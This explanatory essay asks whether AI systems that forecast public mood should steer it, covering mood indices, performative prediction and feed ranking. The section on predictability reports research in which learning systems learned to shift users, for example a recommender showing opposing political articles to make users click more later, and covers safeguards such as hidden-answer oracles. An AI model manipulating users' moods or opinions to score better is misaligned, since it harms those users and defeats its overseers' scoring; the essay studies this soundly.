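# Should AI systems that forecast collective public mood ever act to shift it?

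## What it means to forecast a public's mood and to shift it

Collective mood is the distribution of feelings across a population at a given time, which researchers usually summarise as an average or an index. Polling companies measure it by asking people how they feel. Since about 2010, researchers have also used software to estimate it from posts, searches and conversations. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) lists low cost, speed and fine geographical detail among the advantages of this approach. Some of the organisations able to do this also run feeds or chatbots that affect how people feel, so they can both forecast a public's mood and shift it. People disagree about whether they should ever try to shift it.

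### Emotion, mood, opinion and life satisfaction

Psychologists disagree about what a mood is. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, reports broad agreement only that emotions and moods are always pleasant or unpleasant. On a common textbook account, an emotion is an immediate response to an event or a thought, while a mood is diffuse, lasts longer and has no identifiable trigger. A 1980 manual of psychiatric diagnosis compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. Other researchers reject the distinction. If the textbook account is right, much of what people call collective mood is collective emotion. Public anger after a court verdict, for example, has an obvious trigger and may fade within a week. People still use "collective mood" for both.

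Opinion and life satisfaction are separate. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings, usually at a particular moment) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile). Trust in government falls outside all three. A woman may think a verdict unjust, which is an opinion, feel furious about it one morning, stay irritable for days, and still rate her life eight out of ten. If her anger fades, she may have changed her mind about the verdict or given up.

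Felt affect is the emotion people report feeling, and expressed affect is the emotion that shows in what they write. Both were measured in the summer of 2020, when millions of Americans protested the killing of George Floyd by a police officer. Gallup, the polling company, surveyed random samples of Americans each week. The share reporting anger rose from 25% in late May to 38% a week later, during the protests, then fell to 27% by the second week of June. Reports of happiness dipped slightly and recovered just as fast. Expressed happiness on Twitter recovered more slowly. *Say their names*, a study of twelve years of posts, found that it averaged 6.012 over the whole period, fell to 5.628 on 31 May 2020, the lowest day on record, and did not return to 5.9 until 21 June. People who post are not a random sample of Americans, so the comparison only suggests that expressed affect lagged felt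 affect. But people can keep writing about a grim subject after the feeling has eased, and they can write "happy" at Christmas out of politeness.

An average also hides differences between groups. In the second week of June, Gallup's national figure for anger was within two points of where it had started. Anger among Democrats was back at its late-May level of 29%, but among Republicans it was 28%, up from 20% in late May.

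### Nowcasts and forecasts

A nowcast is an estimate of the present state of something, made from data that arrive faster than official surveys. Kearns (2025), in *Forecasting the Present in Developing Economies*, traces the word from meteorology to economics, where work on the idea began in 2002. Kenya's statistics office publishes GDP about three months after a quarter ends, but the central bank can begin to gauge the quarter after a week, using private data on consumer spending. Economists use the word a little loosely, and Giannone, Reichlin and Banbura, in *Nowcasting*, include the very near future and the very recent past. For mood, it helps to limit "nowcast" to the present and use "forecast" for tomorrow or next week.

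In practice, forecasting a public's mood is very different from shifting it. Lansdall-Welfare, Lampos and Cristianini, in *Nowcasting the mood of the nation* (2012), counted emotional words in 484 million British tweets and found that anger had grown for weeks before the riots of August 2011. They said they could not have predicted the riots, since anger had risen at other times without a riot following.

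### From measuring to acting

Imagine a platform with 100 million users and an anger index that runs from 0 to 100. The platform builds the index from what users write, so it measures the anger they express. The index is usually 30. A court will give its verdict in a divisive case tomorrow, and the platform forecasts that the index will rise to 44 that day.

A working Japanese index shows roughly how a company would produce such a number. In *Quantifying Collective Emotions*, Tamura, Sano and Shiozaki (2025) collect daily counts of Japanese-language posts on X, excluding news organisations, replies and reposts. They score the posts with word lists, using 25 words for anger (newer systems use language models that read words in context). To aggregate, they divide each word's count by a stand-in for the total number of posts, then combine the results so that one common word doesn't dominate.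 A statistical model then estimates the long-term trend and the yearly and weekly cycles to give an expected level for any day. Anger, for example, is higher on weekdays than at weekends.

An event's effect on the public mood is the gap between the actual and expected levels, divided by the expected level. On 1 January 2024, the day of the Noto Peninsula earthquake, the tension index was 58.8% above the expected level. For the invented platform, the effect is (44 − 30) / 30, or about 47%. Tamura and colleagues compute the gap after the event, but the platform has to guess it beforehand, presumably from what users wrote after earlier verdicts. This part of the forecast is much less reliable than the part based on the calendar.

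With 44 on the screen, the platform has five options:

- It can stay silent and leave everything running as it is.
- It can publish the forecast.
- It can warn an outside body, such as the police, a health service or the court.
- It can reorder the feed, so that users see fewer posts likely to anger them.
- It can have a chatbot or an account write to people, to inform them or to calm them down.

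Steering means acting with the aim of changing collective mood, whether openly or not. Reordering the feed to lower the index is steering. Publishing or warning is not steering if the aim is only to inform, though either may well change the mood.

Whatever the platform does, it will measure the public's mood again the next day, and by then its action may have changed that mood.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

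A self-altering forecast is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. The technical literature calls such forecasts "performative". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit the economist Oskar Morgenstern with identifying the problem in 1928, when he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described. A performative forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts or prevent it. When a video service predicts that you will like a clip, it puts the clip at the top, and you watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and it fills up.

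Suppose the anger index would reach 44 if the platform published nothing, and let R(p) be the level it reaches if the platform publishes a forecast of p. If a warning leads officials to explain the ruling early and hotheads to stay at home, we might have R(p) = 44 − 0.4 × (p − 30). Publishing 44 then produces 38.4, so the forecast is too high, while publishing 40 produces exactly 40. If forecasts of anger instead make the public angrier, we might have R(p) = 44 + 0.3 × (p − 30). Publishing 44 then produces 48.2, and the only accurate forecast is 50.

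In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one self-consistent forecast of this kind always exists, provided the outcome is bounded and the public's response has no sudden jumps. The proof answered Morgenstern's objection to public forecasting. But being accurate may not be enough to keep a forecaster out of ethical questions, because in the second public the accurate forecast leaves people six points angrier than no forecast would have.

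Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's error after release into its error on the public as it was before release and the change in error caused by the model's own influence. A learning system rewarded for accuracy can therefore improve by learning to read people better or by pushing them towards states that are easier to predict. They call this second route steering too, and their use of the term doesn't require intent, so an engineer who asks only for a good forecast could end up with a system that shifts the public's mood.

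Acting on a forecast also makes the forecast harder to check. Sometimes a prediction is made in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. If the platform forecasts 44, reorders the feed and then measures 38, it cannot tell whether the action worked or the forecast was too high. To find out, it would have to leave the feeds of some randomly chosen users unchanged and compare the two groups, and even that comparison is less reliable if the groups talk to each other. The new data also go into training the next model. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that none of the observed data contradict, even though a better one exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

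### Why the company that measures can also move

Feed ranking automatically orders posts to decide what each user sees first. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design from company blogs, academic papers and leaks. Filters remove banned material, then a rough selection cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that a given user might want. Models predict how likely that user is to like, comment on or share each one, and the platform combines those probabilities in a weighted sum. A final step breaks up runs of similar posts.

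Say the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 10 for a share. A furious post about the verdict has a 5% chance of a like, 4% of a comment and 2% of a share, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.45. A calm explanation of the ruling has chances of 15%, 1% and 0.5%, so it scores 0.25. The furious post goes first, though nobody at the company chose to promote anger. An engineer can reorder the feed just by subtracting a penalty for the predicted chance that a post will anger the reader. If that chance is 30% for the furious post and 2% for the calm one, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the scores become 0.15 and 0.23, and the calm post goes first. Platforms already subtract such penalties for low-quality news. In a related experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed how many emotional posts some users saw.

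The posts and reactions that train a platform's ranking models can also be used to build a mood index, and Kjell and colleagues point out that technology companies routinely store them. An organization can measure mood without controlling a feed. Mexico's statistics office, for example, has built a prototype that estimates well-being from tweets. A platform can measure mood and also controls the feed. Doing nothing is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because the feed will keep ranking posts by its ordinary weights on the night of the verdict, whether or not anyone has looked at the forecast.

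What a platform could do with this position depends partly on its reach. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) reports that a median of 81% of people across 97 countries had used social media in the past week. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any single action open to it. In the simple market models they review, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalised predictions increase it. Two competing services that users regard as perfect substitutes have none, because users can leave.

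### How big is a shift?

Studies of mood use different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ. For example, the SD of men's height is roughly 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.2 SD, which psychologists by convention call small, is like making every man 1.4 centimetres taller. An effect of 0.02 SD is like adding 1.4 millimetres.

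Suppose individual users' anger scores have an SD of 20 points. The forecast rise of 14 points is then 0.7 SD, which is large. A change to the feed that lowered anger by 0.02 SD would take 0.4 of a point off the index, leaving it at 43.6 instead of 44. No user would notice, but among 100 million users, even a shift this small can change how many are very angry by a large number. If anger follows a bell curve and we call people more than 2 SD above the average "very angry", about 2.3 million users qualify, and shifting the whole curve by 0.02 SD adds or removes about 110,000.

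The SD of an index measures how much the index varies over time, and it is usually far smaller than the differences between people. *Say their names* reports an SD of 0.062, which puts 31 May 2020 about six SD below the long-run average. That was an extraordinary day for the index, but it does not mean that the typical person's feelings moved by six SD, or by anything close to that.

### Four positions and what divides them

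Some people hold that these systems should forecast public mood but never steer it, because a public's feelings are its own response to events. Others want the systems to raise well-being on purpose, arguing that feeds and chatbots already affect mood and may as well improve it. A more cautious group would permit action only to prevent serious harm or with the consent of those affected. Some regard steadying the public mood as a task of government and think platforms should answer to it. People in each group still have to work out which of the five options they would allow on the eve of the verdict. For example, someone who rejects all steering must decide whether to publish a forecast that will inflame people.

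The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how well anyone can measure and forecast collective mood, and how far feeds and chatbots can move it. If the 44 is mostly noise, or the feed can shift it by only half a point, much of the disagreement becomes less urgent. The rest is about values. People differ over whether a system with this ability should aim for calm, happiness, accuracy or what users themselves ask for. They also differ over when help becomes manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

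## The view that these systems should forecast and never steer

Some people would let a platform forecast public anger but forbid it to raise that anger, lower it or hold it steady. The best case for this view draws on philosophy, law and statistics, mostly from writers who were addressing other problems.

### Anger and grief that fit the facts

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr. debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Baldwin spoke with open anger about slavery and what followed it. Buckley didn't dispute the facts, but asked what good the anger would do and warned that white violence would meet it. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) uses the exchange to separate the question of whether anger helps from the question of whether it fits what happened, which people often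 treat as one. She argues that even if anger generally makes things worse, it can still be apt, and that pointing to its consequences doesn't show otherwise. For example, an unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more" gives a partner a second reason for anger.

On her account, anger is apt only if its cause is a real moral violation and not just a disappointment. The angry person must also know about the violation and be angry because of it and in proportion to it. Suppose the court in the invented case acquits an official despite overwhelming evidence. A user who has read the ruling and stays furious for days meets these conditions, but one who is furious about a remark the judge never made does not, even if the mistake is honest.

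Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Something seems to be missing in a person who knows about an injustice and feels nothing, even if that person always acts correctly. People also communicate by expressing anger, which marks a wrong in public and lets them call on others to condemn it. This second point matters more for a platform, because its index counts expressed anger and its feed can hide that expression without changing what people feel. If the platform demotes furious posts on the night of the verdict, the people who wrote them may stay just as furious while fewer people hear them.

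People who suffer an injustice often do better if they stay calm about it. Srinivasan argues that having to choose between a fitting response and their own interests is a further wrong, which she calls "affective injustice". In a footnote, she extends the idea to sadness and despair. Expressed happiness on Twitter hit its record low six days after a police officer killed George Floyd, and a system that had raised it would have made the country look less troubled than it was.

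Srinivasan's argument does not support a ban, because she accepts that giving up one's anger is sometimes a sacrifice worth making, and she is uneasy about telling victims to nurse their anger, which may use them for a cause. She concludes that anyone who wants victims to calm down owes them an explanation of why the consequences of their anger should matter more than whether it is apt. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom she criticises, thinks anger nearly always involves a wish for payback, and that such anger is never apt. Srinivasan replies that many angry people instead want the wrongdoer to recognise the wrong. That is plausible for a betrayed friend, but a crowd's anger may contain more of the wish for payback. An index cannot show which wish is behind the anger, or whether users have read the ruling or a lie about it. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to damp all anger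 about the verdict, but a much weaker reason not to correct the lie.

### What a steered mood no longer tells anyone

Governments, journalists and ordinary citizens learn from public anger. If the platform could steer well enough to hold its index at 30 every day, the index would read 30 after both a fair verdict and an outrageous one, and would no longer show how people had reacted. Even partial steering would make the index less informative. A minister who sees 38 instead of 44 cannot know whether the ruling upset fewer people than expected or the platform intervened. An angry user who sees a calm feed may conclude that nobody else minds.

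The platform could answer that it will publish the size of its push, so that people can estimate what the mood would have been without it. But it can only measure the push by leaving some people alone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a general trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users respond as it predicts while the wider population moves in the opposite direction. A platform in that position would see its own users calm down as predicted and miss the growing anger of everyone else.

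### Consent, mental integrity and power

A doctor can ask each patient for consent before treating them, but a platform cannot do this with a whole public because emotions spread. If 70 million of a platform's 100 million users agreed to a calmer feed, the other 30 million would still read the calmer posts those users wrote, and people who had never joined would still talk to those users. A vote could authorise steering collectively, but the people who lost the vote would not have consented.

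Some lawyers would treat steering as a violation of rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, two legal scholars, proposed a human right to mental self-determination in 2014. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the law professor Nita Farahany defends "cognitive liberty", or self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences, though she writes mainly about devices that read or alter brain activity. A feed reaches people through their senses, as newspapers and sermons do, and a right against all such influence would rule out most of social life. Bublitz and Merkel are more lenient towards influence that people can perceive and weigh than towards influence that bypasses their control. A secretly reordered feed is hard to classify because users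 can see the posts but not why they are there.

The argument from power depends less on how anyone defines a right. A company that can calm the public after a verdict can also calm it before an election or during a strike, and whoever next owns or governs the company inherits that ability. Outsiders would struggle to catch small abuses. Suppose the index differs from an honest forecast by about 5 points on a typical day, and the platform secretly steers the index down by 0.4 points. An outsider with only the index and the forecasts would need about 625 days of steering before the average gap reached twice its standard error.

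### A forecast is also an act

Opponents object that any public forecast influences the public. In 1954, while studying commodity prices, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which people react to. Simon studied the same problem in election forecasts.

Suppose a public reacts strongly to news of its own anger. The anger index reaches 44 if the platform publishes no forecast, and R(p) = 30 + 0.5p if it publishes a forecast of p. If the platform publishes 44, its correct private forecast, anger reaches 52. If it then publishes the previous result at each later verdict of this kind, anger reaches 56, then 58, then 59. The error halves each time, and the only published forecast that comes true is 60, because 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. Publishing that accurate forecast leaves people 16 points angrier than publishing nothing.

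A forecast that comes true after publication is called a fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a picture to explain why one exists. The published forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting anger up the side, both from 0 to 100. A curve shows how much anger each forecast produces, and forecasts that come true lie where it meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because anger cannot fall below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because anger cannot exceed 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this result to forecasts of several numbers at once. If the curve's slope also stays between −1 and 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to it.

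Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. A forecaster who wrongly thought the slope was 0.4 would publish 50 and see a result of 55. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

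The response can also change abruptly as the forecast varies. Suppose officials explain the ruling on television only if the published forecast is 50 or more. A forecast below 50 leaves anger at 55, and a forecast of 50 or more brings it down to 45, so no single number comes true. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such breaks are common wherever decision-makers act on a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an efficient method can handle them by randomising its forecasts. The simplest version of the guarantee requires only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average. In the example, the platform could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49 or 51. Its forecasts and the outcomes would both average 50, though each forecast would be off by 6 points.

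### When several forecasts would come true

Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", and those who do the same "trackers". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Voters appear to include both. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, link shifts towards the leading party to mental shortcuts and shifts towards the trailing party to a concern for fairness. A forecast of anger may likewise keep some users at home and bring others out. Palacio-Vera finds that in a public made up almost entirely of trackers, announcing a fully believed forecast can make it come true, even when no correct private forecast was possible.

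A public like this can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes a forecast p of the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, which makes the true probability p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. If the newspaper kept correcting its forecast, it would end at 90% after starting above 60%, or at 10% after starting below. The table gives the true probability and the expected squared error for five forecasts, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

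| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The newspaper can't choose between the 10% and 90% forecasts on accuracy, though the bank probably survives if it publishes the first and probably fails if it publishes the second. It would score best by announcing that a run is certain. The same problem arises in forecasting a riot after the verdict, where a forecaster with no wish to influence anyone still has to choose between a forecast that makes a riot probable and one that makes a quiet night probable.

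Perdomo and colleagues introduced three relevant definitions in 2020. The performative risk of a model is its expected error on the population that results from its own release. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on that same population. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the population it would produce. In the example, the 60% forecast is stable because data collected after publication would never contradict it, but its risk is more than four times that of the optimal forecast, 100%. The gap can be arbitrarily large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all.

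According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, whoever deploys a model usually wants low performative risk, but stability is easier to find and to certify. Someone who opposes steering has a further reason to prefer stability, because minimizing performative risk rewards a forecaster for using its influence. A stable forecast, or fixed point, only has to be right once people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a fixed point as the standard of honesty for the same reason. They studied proper scoring rules, which normally make honest reporting the best policy, and proved that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. When there are several fixed points, a preference for stability doesn't determine which one to publish.

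### The reward for making people predictable

A forecaster that never publishes anything can still reduce its error by steering public mood if it also affects the feed. Suppose the anger index varies around its expected level with a variance of 25, so even a perfect forecast of that level misses by about 5 points on a typical day. The platform then fills the feed with the same few bland topics every day, and the variance falls to 9. Expected squared error equals the variance plus the square of any systematic error, so it falls from 25 to 9 with no improvement in forecasting. Even if the forecasts got worse and had a systematic error of 3 points, the expected squared error would be 9 + 9 = 18, still lower than the original 25.

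Monotony probably makes people easier to predict. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes studies in which people with more repetitive browsing habits were more predictable. In one, 2,148 German users had an average predictability of about 85%. These findings are correlations, and none of the studies made people's browsing more repetitive and measured the effect.

Whether a learning system would discover this trick depends on how engineers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a program that had to predict two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the right answer was always zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying on the next round and become easy to predict. Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to exploit this. The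 researchers then added an outer loop that ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the programs often learned to give up accuracy in one round to gain it in the next. In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop produced better predictions along with faster changes in users' interests and in who stayed on the service.

The incentive to shift people already existed, and the outer loop revealed it. This should worry a company that thinks its forecaster is harmless because it predicts only one day ahead. If managers keep the combinations of feed and forecasting model that score best each quarter, they may be acting as the outer loop.

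In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system rewarded for clicks instead of accuracy. It showed simulated users 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other, and no chance could rise above 75%. The system learned to spend the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on and much of the second quarter showing articles from the other side, which got few clicks. Then it switched to articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. If ten opposing articles were enough to raise that chance to 75%, the system would average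 16 clicks, 1 from those ten articles and 15 from the remaining 20, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout. The system treated every type of user this way except centrists.

Neither experiment shows that real platforms do this, since the researchers in both built in a way to shift people. But they do show that standard learning methods can find such ways without being told to look for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system had only a record of clicks and no model of users' opinions.

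### What three safeguards repair

Defenders of the view can reply that these are faults in how companies reward and connect their systems, and that companies can fix them.

Developers could score forecasts only when nobody sees them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed such a scheme for a hypothetical AI so capable that its answers might manipulate its users. Now and then, at random, the system hides its answer from everyone, and an automatic check later compares the answer with what happened. Only hidden answers earn a reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network published 6. The network's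 error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

For the excitable public above, such a system would learn to forecast 44, and anger would reach 52 whenever the platform published that number. Readers would have to treat it as an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast. The platform would also need days when no forecast reached the public. If it faces 20 divisive events a year and hides 5% of its forecasts, it gets one scored event a year. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first system may predict the effect of the second answer. A rival platform's published anger forecast would cause the same problem.

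Other researchers have tried to change how forecasters are scored. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits with penalties for failing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that forecasters who compete in a zero-sum contest for accuracy have no incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes. Such a contest would help officials compare what will happen if they explain the ruling early with what will happen if they don't, but they would still have to decide which outcome they want.

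The companies could also separate forecasting from ranking. The forecasting team would have no control over the feed, the ranking system would receive no mood forecasts, and nobody would reward either for making the other's job easier. This would remove the gain from a monotonous feed, unless managers restored it by choosing among combined systems based on how well they forecast. Krueger and colleagues tried a technical version called context swapping, which moves each program from one simulated population to another so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has made. It worked well in their minimal tests but poorly in the news recommender.

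Separation leaves the ranking system free to shift people's moods in pursuit of clicks, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's system shifted opinions. One could also cap the system's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far people's preferences may drift from where a baseline system would have left them, with one cap on each step and another on the total. Setting both caps to zero would forbid any drift from the baseline, but someone has to choose that baseline, and critics of the forecast-only view deny that any feed is neutral. A ban on steering is therefore easier to apply to a company's aims than to every effect of its feed.

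A third safeguard is to publish each forecast to everyone at the same time, so that police forces, advertisers and political campaigns get no private advantage and outsiders can check the record. This safeguard best addresses the worry about power, but it doesn't weaken the public's reaction and may make it more erratic. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) models an electorate in which every voter reacts to the same poll. One poll usually settles the race into a contest between two leaders, but sensible individual responses can also overshoot, and repeated polls in a close three-way race may make support swing back and forth. Public anger could swing in the same way if a high forecast calmed people and a low one made them careless. If publishing a forecast p produces an anger level of R(p) = 110 − 1.5p, a forecast of 44 comes true, but publishing 46 produces 41, publishing 41 produces 48.5,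 and publishing 48.5 produces 37.25.

### The five options on the eve of the verdict

The platform may publish its forecasts or stay silent, but it should decide which before it sees the number. If it published reassuring forecasts and held back alarming ones, it would be steering the public mood through its choice of what to release. Statistics offices avoid a similar suspicion by announcing their release dates in advance. Every evening, the platform could publish for everyone its estimate of how angry people would be if they saw no forecast, and say that publishing it may change the result. People who hold this view must then accept that with the excitable public, publication adds 8 points of anger. If they find that unacceptable, they can choose a rule of never publishing. They cannot make an exception tonight because the forecast is 44, since that would be deciding how angry people should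 be.

A private warning to the police or a hospital is harder to judge because the platform cannot control how they use it. A hospital that calls in extra nurses is preparing for the mood without trying to change it, while a police force that closes a square in advance may also be trying to change it. The safest course is to give outside bodies the public forecast at the same time as everyone else.

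The view rules out reordering the feed to lower the index, even for one night. The effects might also outlast that night. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how users' responses to a temporary boost can enter a recommender's training data and change what it shows them after the boost ends.

A chatbot may explain the ruling accurately to a user who asks about it, even if this makes the user angrier. It must not use a forecast that people will be angry as a reason to write to them unprompted.

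## The view that they should raise well-being on purpose

Welfarists judge an action by how well it makes people's lives go. They would ask how much the platform's users are suffering and whether the platform could reduce that suffering without unacceptable downsides. On this view, a company that can make 100 million people slightly less miserable should do so unless it has a reason not to.

### Happiness as a public aim

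In *The Greatest Happiness Principle*, the economist Richard Layard defends happiness as a goal of policy, reviving Jeremy Bentham's idea that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. He argues that people can give reasons why health or autonomy is good, but when asked why happiness is good, they can only answer that it is self-evident. Since other people count as much as we do, he argues, their happiness matters as much as ours. Layard was writing about governments, but he also observes that advertising changes people's tastes. This entitles the public to ask whether the change is for the better, and the same question applies to social media feeds.

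Layard and Srinivasan disagree about the value of anger. If happiness is the only thing good in itself, fitting anger is valuable only for its effects. A welfarist might still want more of it if, for example, fury at a wrongful acquittal led to a retrial and fairer courts.

Unlike Bentham, Layard gives extra weight to relieving misery. He measures social welfare by adding up h^α/α for everyone, where h is a person's happiness and α is at most 1. Suppose one person rates their happiness at 2 out of 10 and another at 8, and each gains a point. If α is 1, as Bentham assumed, the two gains count equally. If α is −1, the unhappier person's gain counts 12 times as much, and if α is −5, about 2,000 times. Layard thinks the main debate in ethics should now be about the value of α.

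α affects the claim that small gains add up, such as a shift of 0.02 SD that takes about 110,000 users out of the "very angry" group. With a low α, the value of the shift depends mainly on what happens to the most distressed users. A calmer feed that slightly cheered contented users but left grieving ones feeling alone could do harm overall, even if average happiness rose.

Layard also counts happiness over months and years. A welfarist platform would therefore need evidence that reducing expressed anger on one night leaves people better off later.

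### Choosing what a feed should maximise

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, proposes how a company might try to raise well-being. It would first identify and involve the people affected, then choose a measure of well-being with them. The company would use the measure to judge its managers, train its algorithms, or both, and would revise the measure as results came in. Stray includes managers because they can make changes that adjusting an algorithm's weights cannot, such as switching to a chronological feed.

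In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue that a platform can't only avoid harm, because its ranking system needs something to maximise. With only a rule against false stories, for example, a news recommender would have no way to choose among the true ones. But they regard long-term well-being as a major open problem, since companies would have to define it, measure it on a working product and optimise for it over months or years. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes systems that maximise collective well-being, but acknowledges that existing measures of it are hard to estimate from real-time data. It is tempting to use an anger index instead, because one is available every day.

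### Is any feed neutral?

Welfarists argue that a platform that refuses to steer people's moods still affects them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) calls feeds "inherently value-laden" and describes the values in current feeds as a by-product of maximising engagement. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that a post's rank influences how people engage with it without their noticing.

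Facebook's *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) presents the opposite view, that platforms reflect whatever is on people's minds. Before a World Cup, posts about soccer increase because people are thinking about soccer. People's interests explain how many posts there are, but ranking still determines which ones people see first. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* describes a study in which computer scientists at Cornell and Berkeley found that X's algorithm amplified posts expressing strong emotions, especially anger.

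On the night of the verdict, the platform could rank posts by engagement, by time or in a way that takes mood into account. Engagement ranking, as in the earlier example, puts the furious post above the calm explanation. It can also make popular posts more popular by showing them first. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulates a feed that puts the most reshared posts first, where posts that become popular early are expected to crowd out newer ones regardless of quality.

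A chronological feed needs no predictions or weights. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, which shows most posts in order of time. One participant liked this order because nobody manipulates it, while another missed an algorithm that put the most relevant posts at the top. But ordering by time favours people who post a lot. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which each followed account gets attention in proportion to how much it posts. If a user follows 100 accounts, and five furious ones post 20 times each that night while the rest post once, those five supply 100 of the 195 posts, or 51% of the feed.

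Mood-aware ranking puts calm explanations first, but it also demotes justified anger and lets the company lower the public's mood as well as raise it.

Every feed has effects, but some give the company running them much more control over what those effects are. A chronological feed favours frequent posters, whoever they are, and the company can't easily use it to calm people after one verdict and stir them up after the next. People who worry about the company's power can accept that no feed is neutral and still prefer a chronological one.

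The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every intentional influence. A restaurant has to choose some level of lighting, so it may as well choose a pleasant one, but that doesn't entitle it to dim the lights to make the bill harder to read. Diners can't complain merely that the lighting affected them, but they can object to how the restaurant used it or if it hid its purpose.

The argument is strongest for the standing rules that rank posts. A platform must give the angry reaction some weight, even if that weight is zero, and it might as well consider well-being when it decides. But it doesn't have to change the feed because tomorrow's mood forecast is 44, since it could leave its usual rule in place. To justify the change, a welfarist must also assume that knowingly allowing preventable misery is as bad as causing it. People who judge acts only by their consequences will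 accept this, but many others will not.

Companies could avoid some of this by letting users choose, though someone would still have to set the default. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) describes a social network where anyone can build a feed algorithm and users can pick among them. Stray considers user control essential but insufficient, because most people keep the default settings and because choices that suit each person can be bad for the community.

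### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would stop trying to help people find relevant content and instead try to help them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that interacting with friends is better for well-being than passively watching videos, and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

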